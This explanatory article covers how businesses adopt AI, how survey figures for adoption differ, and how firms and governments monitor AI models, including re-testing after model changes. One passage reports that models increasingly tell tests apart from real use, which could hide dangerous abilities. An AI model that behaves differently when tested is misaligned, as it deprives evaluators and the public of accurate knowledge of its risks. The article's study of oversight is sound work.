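# Business adoption of AI and the monitoring of AI progress

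## What it means to monitor AI progress

Monitoring AI progress means repeatedly measuring what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, so that people notice changes in time to act on them. Governments, research groups and the companies that build the systems all do some of this. It matters to ordinary businesses too, because the system behind an AI product they bought can be replaced within a year by a more capable one under the same name.

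Suppose, for example, that a firm reviewed Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, in August 2025 and approved it for its staff. That November, Microsoft began to make OpenAI's GPT-5 the default model. Users could turn GPT-5 off at first but not later, according to Microsoft's *GPT-5 becomes the default Copilot model* (2025), a notice to customers' administrators. In May 2026 the default in Excel and PowerPoint became Claude, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and in July OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 became the preferred model across the suite, according to a trade-press account, IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*. OpenAI promised deeper analysis in Excel and help with complex work across departments in *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's list of Copilot news for 2026 has ten announcements of new models between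 27 April and 11 November, about one every three weeks. Not all of them replaced a default; in September, for instance, Microsoft added two models to a menu from which users choose.

Microsoft advised that a firm does not need to repeat its review each time the model changes. In *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a Microsoft employee who posts as tannerbriggs (2025) argued that a new model leaves data handling, compliance settings and the surrounding safety systems unchanged, and that Microsoft runs its own security and responsible-AI reviews during each update. That is a fair argument against repeating a data-protection review, which covers where customer data go and who can read them. But it does not establish what the tool can now do, and tannerbriggs listed better reasoning and better handling of images, audio and video among the effects of an update.

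Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view on model changes in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They think an evaluation covers one version of a model, and that the model needs another review when an updated version goes into use. They also accept that not every use needs an outside evaluation. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening warrants one. So whether the firm can safely follow Microsoft's advice depends a good deal on what its staff do with Copilot, and that may change once Copilot can do more.

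The answer on data protection also changed. In August 2025 OpenAI was not a "subprocessor" for Copilot, meaning an outside company that may process customers' data on Microsoft's behalf, but by July 2026 it was. Microsoft gave administrators from 9 to 24 July to refuse models that OpenAI runs itself, and switched the setting on for eligible customers who did nothing (*OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, 2026). *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) explains that some requests can now go to machines operated by OpenAI instead of Microsoft.

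The firm therefore faces two questions that surveys often merge: whether it controls the AI it already uses, and whether it knows what AI can now do. Control of the AI in use is usually called internal AI oversight, and it covers an inventory of tools, approval, testing, logs and a response to failures. Catching the July deadline was a matter of oversight, but an administrator who caught it might still assume that Copilot has the same abilities it had when it was approved. Conversely, a manager can follow every model release in the news without knowing which AI tools the sales team uses.

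### Developers, adopters and evaluators

A developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains and releases AI models. An adopter is a business that uses AI models or products from others; the term in EU law is "deployer". Adopters often get models through a supplier such as Microsoft, which builds developers' models into its own product, Copilot.

The models in question are general-purpose, meaning that they can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text or producing images. This definition comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that over 100 experts helped to produce. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. One example is Copilot's Cowork, which works across a user's email,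 calendar and files. Gains in an agent's capability change what it does as well as what it writes, and its errors can include emails sent or files altered by mistake.

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, often in a risky field such as cyberattack or biology. The evaluator gives the model tasks, scores the results and compares them with those of human experts or earlier models. The evaluator is looking for the limits of the model, including abilities that no customer has asked for, whereas a business might run a trial before a purchase to find out whether the product does a particular job well enough in its own offices.

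### The path of information

Most knowledge about a new model starts with its developer. Kalkar and colleagues use the term "upstream information" for how the developer built and tested the model, which errors it found before release, and which safeguards it added. In principle, this information passes from the developer to outside evaluators, then to public bodies, and finally to the businesses that use the model, but some of it is lost at every step.

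Evaluators outside the company often get only "black-box" access, which means they can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even this access is at the developer's discretion, and evaluators rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or basic documentation of training and deployment. An evaluator who sees only outputs can tell that a model failed a task but may struggle to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. Developers have also demanded results on very tight schedules. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

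Kalkar and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate concerns about security and trade secrets. They propose confidentiality duties, controlled environments for sensitive material and an arbiter for disputes, so that a company cannot decide alone which evidence to withhold. Evaluators' access may also be widening. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators with privileges like those of employees, though disagreements over what the evaluators may publish began almost at once.

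The findings also have to reach a public body, unless a public body did the testing, as some government institutes founded since 2023 do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes an assessment of one company's published rules for dangerous capabilities. The company aimed to inform governments when it judged that a model had reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It kept discretion over what to share and did not commit to publishing evaluation reports. The assessors gave the company 50% for sharing results. Under such a rule, the developer decides both whether a threshold has been crossed and what to send, and it need not tell any official about a steady rise in capability below the threshold.

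More than one company has gaps of this kind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists pre-deployment testing, safety practices and downstream impacts among the areas where information is lacking. Even with full disclosure, the results of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, would be hard to interpret. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), it is hard to translate a benchmark result into a level of risk because benchmarks often miss important capabilities and research on how AI might cause serious harm is at an early stage.

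The evaluations that reach a business may not cover what it needs to know, which is how a product behaves with its own staff, data and customers. Kalkar and colleagues object that plans for independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks and on the model by itself. They also hold that a finding applies only to the version and setting that the evaluator examined. This limit matters greatly for Copilot, which may send different prompts to different models inside software that Microsoft wrote. A published test of GPT-5.6 therefore describes only one component of what the customer bought. Microsoft's notices do not fill the gap. Customers can subscribe to its list of subprocessors, and Microsoft advises them to check their settings because some AI subprocessors are on by default. The list identifies who may process a customer's data, which helps the customer control that processing,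 but it does not describe what the product can do.

An adopter that wants more information can ask the developer for it, but may not get it. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own algorithmic system. When the state's auditor requested data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete data on time, which hindered later audits.

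Information should also flow back from the businesses that adopt AI. They see how a model behaves in daily work, where it fails and what users try to do with it, but often nobody collects this information. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that such follow-up does not happen by default. It suggests a low-cost first step for governments, which is to have officials gather evidence of harm from public channels. It also suggests an ombudsman to receive citizens' reports and a duty to report major incidents.

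### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

Before any of the models named so far came out, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments build their own permanent capacity to measure and monitor AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, a developer whose systems such monitoring would cover. They had in mind facial recognition, deepfakes and biased software, for which governments had been unprepared. They pointed out that officials manage the economy with regular inflation figures but learned about AI by occasionally consulting experts, which was too slow.

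Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. Monitoring means measuring repeatedly over time, so that someone notices when the answer changes. Their example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems and found that accuracy varied with people's gender and skin type. A year later NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred systems and found large demographic disparities. Both were audits at a point in time, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results because suppliers keep updating their systems. In the Copilot case, testing GPT-5 in November 2025 would be measurement, and running the same test on each later model and comparing the scores would be monitoring.

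Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to track two categories of things:

- **The capabilities and impacts of systems already in use.** This includes bias, robustness (whether a system still works when conditions change) and concrete cases of harm.
- **The development and deployment of new capabilities.** Here governments would follow benchmark scores, count research papers by topic, and watch the inputs to progress, such as computing power, data and money. A rise in computing power can give warning before a finished system appears.

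Comparing trends would show things that no single series can, such as whether AI tools for attacking computer systems are developing much faster than tools for defending them. If they were, a government could put money into defence. One of the suggested pilot projects was to monitor businesses' adoption of AI, or their spending on it, in each sector.

Whittlestone and Clark argued that government should monitor AI progress in-house, rather than leave it to universities and consultancies, because they expected the results to fit policy better if the people measuring worked close to the people deciding. The work would also train public servants to understand the technology, give government datasets and tools it could reuse, and make it less dependent on third parties. Outsiders could still do part of the work, provided that government set the objectives and kept the core infrastructure. One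 risk was that a government might pay for a measurement body with no link to the officials who make decisions. To avoid this, Whittlestone and Clark proposed starting with small pilots, each for a policy team that had asked for it.

Whittlestone and Clark's proposal is dated in its reliance mainly on public research and products that anyone could buy. It allowed for confidential exchanges about security threats but expressly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal information. A government that tests only products on sale learns about a model no earlier than customers do. Five years later, *The Closing Window* calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with protection for whistleblowers. It argues that a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

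Whittlestone and Clark ended with three predictions of what would follow if governments did not adopt such a scheme:

1. Private interests would take advantage of the missing infrastructure to deploy AI whose costs fall on other people, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
2. The gap between what companies know and what governments know would widen. Deployments would take policymakers by surprise, and they would legislate in haste, imprecisely and with poor information.
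3. Others would fill the gap, most likely private companies paying for measurement that serves narrow commercial interests over broad civic ones.

### Three meanings of "outpacing"

The claim that AI is outpacing the monitoring of it can mean three things, each of which could be true while the others are false. None of them can be measured in a common unit, because adoption is a share of firms, capability is a set of test scores, and a public body's capacity is some mixture of staff, access and legal powers. Often the most workable comparison is the delay between a change and the time when someone who can act on it finds out.

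For a business, the most relevant comparison is between how fast firms adopt AI and how fast they extend their inventories, approvals and logs to cover it. Adoption and oversight both happen inside the firm, so a survey can in principle measure them, and managers can close the gap by hiring auditors or slowing purchases.

The gap between what AI can do and what firms know about it is harder to measure. Developers release models on their own schedule, and a firm learns about them only when somebody checks. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing executive quoted by IDM, said, "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill." He has a product to sell, but Microsoft's own announcements came more often than every 60 days. At the pace of 2026, a firm that reviewed its tools once a year would find well over ten new models in Copilot each time. Most firms need to know only about the changes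 that affect their own work, but somebody has to look at the rest to tell which those are.

Comparing AI capability with the capacity of public bodies is a concern for governments and the institutes that test models for them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm. When a firm notices progress late, the usual consequence is that it does a review later than it should have. *The Closing Window* sets a stricter standard, that governments should know when to restrain development before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous system.

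## How fast businesses are adopting AI

The Census Bureau found that about a quarter of US businesses used AI in the autumn of 2026, up from 17% a year earlier. Other surveys from the same year put the share at almost nine in ten. Most of the gap arises because the surveys cover different firms and ask different questions, and some give a bank with 50,000 employees far more weight than a shop with three. Anyone comparing adoption with the improvement of AI models, or with firms' own controls, has to choose which measure of adoption to use.

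### How the Census Bureau counts

The official US figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Once a year, the bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses from its register. Businesses without employees are outside the survey, as are farms and government bodies.
2. It divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 firms, each with a similar mix of industries and places.
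3. Every two weeks it invites one panel to answer online. After twelve weeks the first panel's turn comes again, so a firm gets four or five questionnaires before the bureau replaces the whole sample.
4. The firm reports whether it used AI in the previous two weeks. It can answer yes, no or "do not know".
5. The bureau weights the replies, so that states, industries and sizes of firm with few replies still count in proportion. It then divides the weight of the firms that said yes by the weight of all firms that answered the question, including those that did not know.

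Apart from these corrections, every firm counts once, whatever its size.

The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* is voluntary, and the version with extra questions on AI takes about 20 minutes, according to the 2025 questionnaire. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered that version between November 2025 and February 2026, a response rate of only around 10%. Two years earlier the rate was about 16%. Weighting can correct for a shortage of replies from, say, small builders in Ohio, but not for a difference in willingness to answer between firms that use AI and similar firms that don't. The correction for size is also coarse, because it puts all firms with 20 or more employees in one class.

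The panels rotate, so consecutive fortnightly surveys cover different firms. A small change between two surveys may therefore not reflect a change in adoption. An average of six surveys includes each panel once and is a better guide to the trend.

### Three versions of the question

When the Census Bureau first asked businesses about AI, in September 2023, it asked whether they had used it "in producing goods or services". The bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reported a share of 3.8%, which had risen to about 10% by September 2025. The question's wording excluded much of what firms do with AI, such as using it for marketing materials, accounts and new product ideas, which are examples given by EIG, a US think tank.

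In the summer of 2025, AI use among the largest firms seemed to fall in the old Census series. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported an estimate from the Census data, weighted by firms' number of employees, that 11% of Americans were using AI at work, one percentage point lower than before. It called demand for the technology "surprisingly flimsy". A survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues also suggested a slowdown, with the share of Americans using generative AI at work falling from 46% in June to 37% in September 2025. Later Census results do not show a lasting stall, though the bureau had changed its question by then.

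A government shutdown stopped the survey from 6 October to 16 November 2025. When it resumed, the bureau asked about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share reporting use was 17.3%. Little of that jump can be real growth. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff note (Allen, 2026), reports that the old series gained 3.9 points in the year to September 2025. At that pace, two months would add less than one point, which leaves about six for the new wording. The effect also varied by industry, so no single conversion factor can join the old series to the new one. Allen found that the new question raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where a firm might well use AI in its office but not on the production line.

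Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's regularly updated copy of the Census figures, shows that the share under the second wording rose from 17.3% in the two weeks to 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The average was 17.9% across the first six surveys and 23.3% across the last six. Growth sped up, from 2.5 points in the 22 weeks to 19 April to 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks. The bureau replaced its sample at the end of July and the share barely changed (21.5% before, 21.8% after), so the rise does not seem to come from asking the same firms repeatedly.

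Firms also appear to predict their own adoption fairly well, at least six months ahead. In the winter of 2025–26, their answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and the actual share in late July was 21.8%. Allen noticed a similar match in the first half of 2025.

Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated six-survey averages from the bureau's file. In the surveys to early October 2026, the average for firms with 250 or more employees was 40.7%, up from around 30% in January, the first such average under the second wording. In the same surveys, the share was 33.5% for firms with 100 to 249 employees, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99, and between 21% and 24% for all four classes below 50. Firms with one to four employees (23.3%) were slightly ahead of those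 with five to nine (21.1%). About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, so the national figure stays close to the small firms' figures.

AI use grew significantly only among firms with at least 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Use differed more between industries than between most size classes. In the survey that closed on 3 May, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% in retail.

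The bureau changed the question again in October 2026. On 29 September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents (Executive Order 14434). From 19 October, the bureau asked firms whether they had used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also replaced the question's general examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with ones closer to daily business, such as "generative SI for marketing, product design, or coding".

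IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey with the new name, while "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9% and "yes" from 24.6% to 24.2%. It adds that nobody has established that the new name caused the change. The name probably explains much of it, because the "do not know" share had changed little since late 2025, when it was 10% to 11%. But the survey also went to a different panel from the previous one, and the new examples could have changed some answers. The clearest test will come when the bureau puts the new question to panels that last answered the old one twelve weeks earlier.

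The new name had much less effect on the headline figure. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. In the next survey, for the two weeks to 1 November, 25.0% of all firms said they used AI, the highest share so far.

### How 18% and 78% can describe the same country

Surveys of executives give much higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The share was 78% in the US, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. BTOS put the US share at 18% in December 2025. Most of the 60-percentage-point difference between the two US figures can be explained.

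Weighting explains some of the 60-point gap between the 78% and 18% estimates. The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's monthly panel survey of executives. Yotzov and colleagues describe it as a share of firms, but Allen explains that the calculation weights each firm by its number of employees, so it means that about 78% of workers are at firms that use AI. Firms with 250 or more employees are the heaviest users, and they employ 56% of the workforce although they make up 0.9% of US firms. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the BTOS share rose from 18% to 32% when Bonney and colleagues weighted the answers by employment. That accounts for 14 of the 60 points.

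Counting each firm once lowers the Atlanta figure only to 69.4%, still far above 18%, because the sample leans towards larger firms. Just 38% of the executives who answered were at firms with fewer than 50 employees. (The 69.4% is close to the 69% average for the four countries only by coincidence.) The employment-weighted results, 32% and 78%, are therefore the fairer pair to compare.

The survey questions also differ. The executives chose from a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. Their firm counted as a user if they ticked any of the seven. The bureau asked one general question about AI use in the past two weeks. A list reminds people of technologies they might not otherwise think of as AI.

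A narrower comparison takes only large language models from the list. These are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 54% of workers, weighted by employment, were at firms that used them to generate text. The closest BTOS question, from the longer AI questionnaire, is about whether workers use AI in their tasks. With the same weighting, the figure was 41%. This is higher than the 32% for use in a business function, partly because some employees use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it.

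| What the survey counts | Census Bureau | Atlanta Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI, each firm counting once | 18% | 69% |
| Any AI, weighted by employees | 32% | 78% |
| AI in workers' tasks (Census) or text generation (Atlanta Fed), weighted by employees | 41% | 54% |

The gap is now 13 points. Allen thinks differences in sample and firm size account for a considerable share of the original gap. They do account for a considerable share of the 14 points above, but the definition of AI use seems to matter more.

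The remaining 13 points may have to do with who answers. About 70% of the Atlanta respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, according to *Firm Data on AI*. The bank's staff recruit them by telephone and verify who they are. Yotzov and colleagues see this as a strength, since executives should know what their firms do. Some BTOS respondents answer "do not know", but excluding those answers would raise the 18% only to about 20%. But Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

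Other surveys differ for similar reasons. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small businesses and found that 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). That is about four times the Census share for firms with fewer than 50 employees. Owners who seek out an investment bank's business programme are not typical, and the report describes only the businesses surveyed. The trend may be more useful than the 86% figure itself. The share was 56% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, so adoption has spread quickly among ambitious small firms too.

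The consultancy McKinsey reports the highest figure. Almost nine in ten of its survey respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that McKinsey collected 1,719 online responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, and that 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Organisations that large have many departments, and only one has to use AI for the respondent to answer yes. The figure was 88% in 2025, and it is now so close to 100% that it is of little use for measuring the speed of adoption.

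Estimates vary widely in Britain, as they do in the United States. Yotzov and colleagues list figures from 9% of firms in an official survey for 2023 to 49% in a 2025 survey by the Institute of Directors, a business association. Some of that difference is real growth. In their own British panel, which was asked the same question both times, adoption rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% about nine months later.

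Surveys of workers tend to fall in the middle, because a random worker is much more likely to work at a large company than a random firm is to be one. Allen cites a household survey from November 2025 in which 41% of the workforce used generative AI for their jobs, almost ten percentage points more than a year earlier. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports Census data in which about 55% of workers used AI on the job.

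Allen recommends BTOS for measuring the share of businesses that have adopted AI and treats the Atlanta figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools. That seems right, and BTOS also has the advantage of new results every two weeks. But the survey probably undercounts firms with AI use to monitor, because an employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot creates work for internal oversight even if the firm doesn't consider itself an adopter.

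### Breadth and depth

Breadth of adoption is the share of firms that use AI at all, while depth is how much of a firm's work involves AI. A florist who used a chatbot to write one advertisement in the past two weeks can answer yes to the Census question, and so can a bank with AI in every department.

Bonney and colleagues used the bureau's longer questionnaire, which listed 15 business functions, and found that 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common (52% of users), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production and distribution were among the least common. When workers used generative AI, the most common task was writing or editing (85%), and 65% of firms limited it to three tasks or fewer. Two thirds used AI only to help people with their tasks, not to take over any of those tasks. Firms that used AI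 in more functions also tended to report better business performance, but this may be because firms that are doing well have more money to spend on AI.

People also spend little time using AI at work. More than two thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI in a typical week, but the average was only 1.5 hours. According to Allen, 12% of workers used generative AI for their jobs every day in November 2025, less than a third of those who used it at work.

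Unsurprisingly, most firms report little change in their results. About nine in ten executives in the four-country survey said AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and reduce employment by 0.7%. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 93% of users reported a positive impact, but this included time saved, which may not appear in a firm's accounts, and only 18% of users had fully integrated AI into their core operations. More users are applying AI to weightier work. The share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while the share using it for marketing text fell from 74% to 65%.

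McKinsey's results suggest that AI use is deepening mainly at large companies. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, meaning they had gone beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. According to ICTbusiness, the effect on companies' overall finances still lags behind adoption.

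Companies that are scaling agents are doing so in only a few parts of the business. Across all of McKinsey's respondents, 12% were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM. These shares are small, but because agents act as well as write, the increase from 27% to 40% may matter more for a company's exposure to mistakes than a similar rise in the number of firms that use a chatbot for advertisements. BTOS would not show that increase, because nearly all of those companies would already have been answering yes.

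## How businesses monitor the AI they use

Most large companies say they have rules for their use of AI. Far fewer say they can see all the AI their staff use, or continuously monitor the AI in their suppliers' products.

Two documents set out what internal AI oversight should include. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes governance under the framework as a continuing task that includes assigning responsibility, cataloguing systems and monitoring them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. Auditors can certify a firm against the ISO standard, but the certificate covers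 the management system and not any particular model, so a certified firm may still use a tool that gives wrong answers.

### The parts of internal oversight

Oversight starts with an inventory of tools and agents, since nobody can test or stop a system they don't know about. Each entry should name the tool's owner, the data and systems it can reach, and the model it runs on. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), which draws on a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, recommends a single registry for all models and agents in use. It also recommends that no agent go into use unless it is registered, has an owner, and can be observed and stopped. An inventory may be out of date within months, because staff build their own agents and suppliers add AI to software the firm already has. In the Copilot case, an entry from November 2025 would still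 have named GPT-5 after the default in Excel became Claude. The companies in IBM's survey expected to run an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027, which is too many to track by hand.

Approval of an AI tool needs a written standard and a person who can refuse. It also needs a deadline, because staff who wait too long will bypass the process. Approval should cover the particular use as well as the product, since staff may use an approved tool for riskier work.

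Some firms also skip their own approval process when they are in a hurry. In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY published a survey of 202 senior decision-makers on AI at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% of them had a formal policy on AI governance. Yet 47% knew that their organisation had bypassed its process to deploy AI faster, according to *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance processes* (Gonzalez, 2026). Skipping a review can mean missing problems. Among companies that put deployments through formal review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. Companies may mostly review the systems they already worry about, though, so unreviewed systems are not necessarily as faulty.

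The firm also needs tests on its own tasks, because a public benchmark doesn't contain its forms, its products or its customers' spelling. A useful test has real cases, including awkward ones, with answers that experienced staff have agreed on and a scoring rule that the firm wrote before it saw any results. The test is of little use if all the cases are easy or the supplier chose them. A test of an agent should also cover its actions, such as whether it tries to make a payment without authority. Nearly 30% of organisations in research by Optro, which sells risk-management software, had never tested for failures such as loss of control over an agent, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026).

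When a supplier changes or retires a model, the firm should run its tests again. The technology executives in IBM's survey put the average useful life of a model at about 14 months, so a firm that tests once a year would test most models only once. To re-test, the firm needs notice of the change and a record of the old test cases and the old model's answers. It also helps to have both models available for a few weeks. A supplier may provide neither the notice nor the overlap, and many customers don't watch their suppliers closely. IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) describes another IBM survey, of more than 3,200 executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East, in which 21% continuously monitored the risks of other companies' AI.

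Logs record what a system received, what it did, which model version it used and who approved the result. If the log leaves out the version, a firm that notices more errors can't tell whether a new model caused them. Alerts flag unusual entries, such as an agent opening personnel files at night, but staff soon ignore alerts that go off every hour. EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that use agents, and reported in December that 52% applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents.

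To stop a system, the firm needs a technical means, such as revoking an agent's permissions, and someone available at any hour with the authority to use it. It also needs another way to do the work, or managers will hesitate to stop the system. Stopping an agent does not restore the files it has altered, so IBM's report also calls for rollback, which returns systems to an earlier state. The technology executives reported an average of 54 agent incidents in the past year, and 17% of these took more than four hours to contain. Without rehearsals, a firm may not discover that its shutdown method doesn't work until an incident occurs.

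The board needs a few figures that can get worse as well as better, such as the number of tools without an owner, overdue tests, incidents and refused approvals. It learns little from the number of policies the firm has written. Naming a director as responsible for AI risk also doesn't settle who answers for a failure. In the survey IT-Online describes, 98% of executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked who was responsible for harm from AI agents, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. Eight in ten executives said an AI incident had reached their board or top management in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations reported changing policy in response.

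### A worked example of re-testing

Suppose a firm uses an AI tool to sort customers' emails into orders, complaints and refund requests. It has kept 200 old emails that its staff sorted by hand, and the tool sorted 188 of them (94%) correctly. The supplier then changes the model. The firm runs the same emails again, and the new model sorts 180 (90%) correctly.

The simplest check treats the two runs as separate samples of 200 emails. The standard error measures how much the difference between two such pass rates varies by chance:

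√(0.94 × 0.06 / 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured drop, which gives 4 ± 5.3 points, or anything from a gain of 1.3 points to a drop of 9.3. Because the interval includes zero, the firm can't rule out that the drop is due to chance. It also can't conclude that the new model is as good as the old one, since a true drop of nine points would fit the results too.

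A better check uses the fact that both models sorted the same emails. An email that both models got right, or both got wrong, gives no information about which model is better. Only the emails whose result changed matter, and the newly wrong ones must outnumber the newly right ones by eight. If the models were equally good, each changed email would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With *b* newly wrong and *c* newly right emails out of *n*, the standard error of the drop is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*. Here are two ways in which the pass rate could fall from 94% to 90%:

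| Emails whose result changed | 95% interval for the drop | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 8 newly wrong, 0 newly right | 1.3 to 6.7 points | 0.8% |
| 14 newly wrong, 6 newly right | −0.3 to 8.3 points | 12% |

In the first case, the new model is very probably worse at this job. In the second, the drop could easily be due to chance. If the firm accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, it can call the drop real when the new model corrected no more than two of the old model's mistakes. The firm can do this check only if it kept the old model's answer to each email. If it has only the two percentages, it would need about 720 emails in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 94% to 90%.

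The firm should still read the failures before it decides what to do, because eight misplaced orders may take an hour to fix, while eight missed complaints could drive customers away. Some models also give different answers to the same email on different days, so the firm could run the old model twice to see how many results change without a new model.

This test covers only the job that the firm already gives the tool. The firm could re-test after every update and still not know whether the new model can do other jobs, such as issuing refunds by itself.

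### What managers say about their controls

Surveys are the main evidence on how many firms monitor the AI they use. In one of the larger ones, the research company Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers for Avanade, a technology consultancy. The respondents worked at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that 87% thought their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control the use of AI.

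Even a manager with decent controls could easily agree with that statement, so the difference by company size is more informative. At companies with revenue below $5 billion, 90% wanted better controls, compared with 70% at larger ones. The figures were lower for more specific questions. About 45% believed their people used AI output without checking it, and 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. Among companies that had quickly deployed or scaled AI, 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions.

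The figure of 77% is often quoted from IBM's surveys with the research firm Oxford Economics, but press accounts attach it to two different claims. In June 2026, IBM (2026) reported that 77% of organisations in its survey of 2,000 technology executives found AI adoption outpacing their governance. In November, IBM (2026) published a survey of 1,667 chief AI officers and similar executives, 75% of whom said that governance, risk or compliance delayed action by AI. Among the 100 British respondents the share was 77%, according to ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance*. That headline could easily lead a reader to take the second 77% as confirmation of the first, although the second is the share who said governance, risk or compliance delayed AI.

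For the United Kingdom and Ireland, IBM (2026) gave a different figure, 83%, for the share of organisations where adoption outpaces governance. The November survey had only 100 British respondents, so the margin of error would be about eight points either way even in a random sample, and the British 77% doesn't differ meaningfully from the worldwide 75%. A third 77%, which IBM (2026) reported in May, is the share of chief executives who said that the leadership of technology and of talent was converging.

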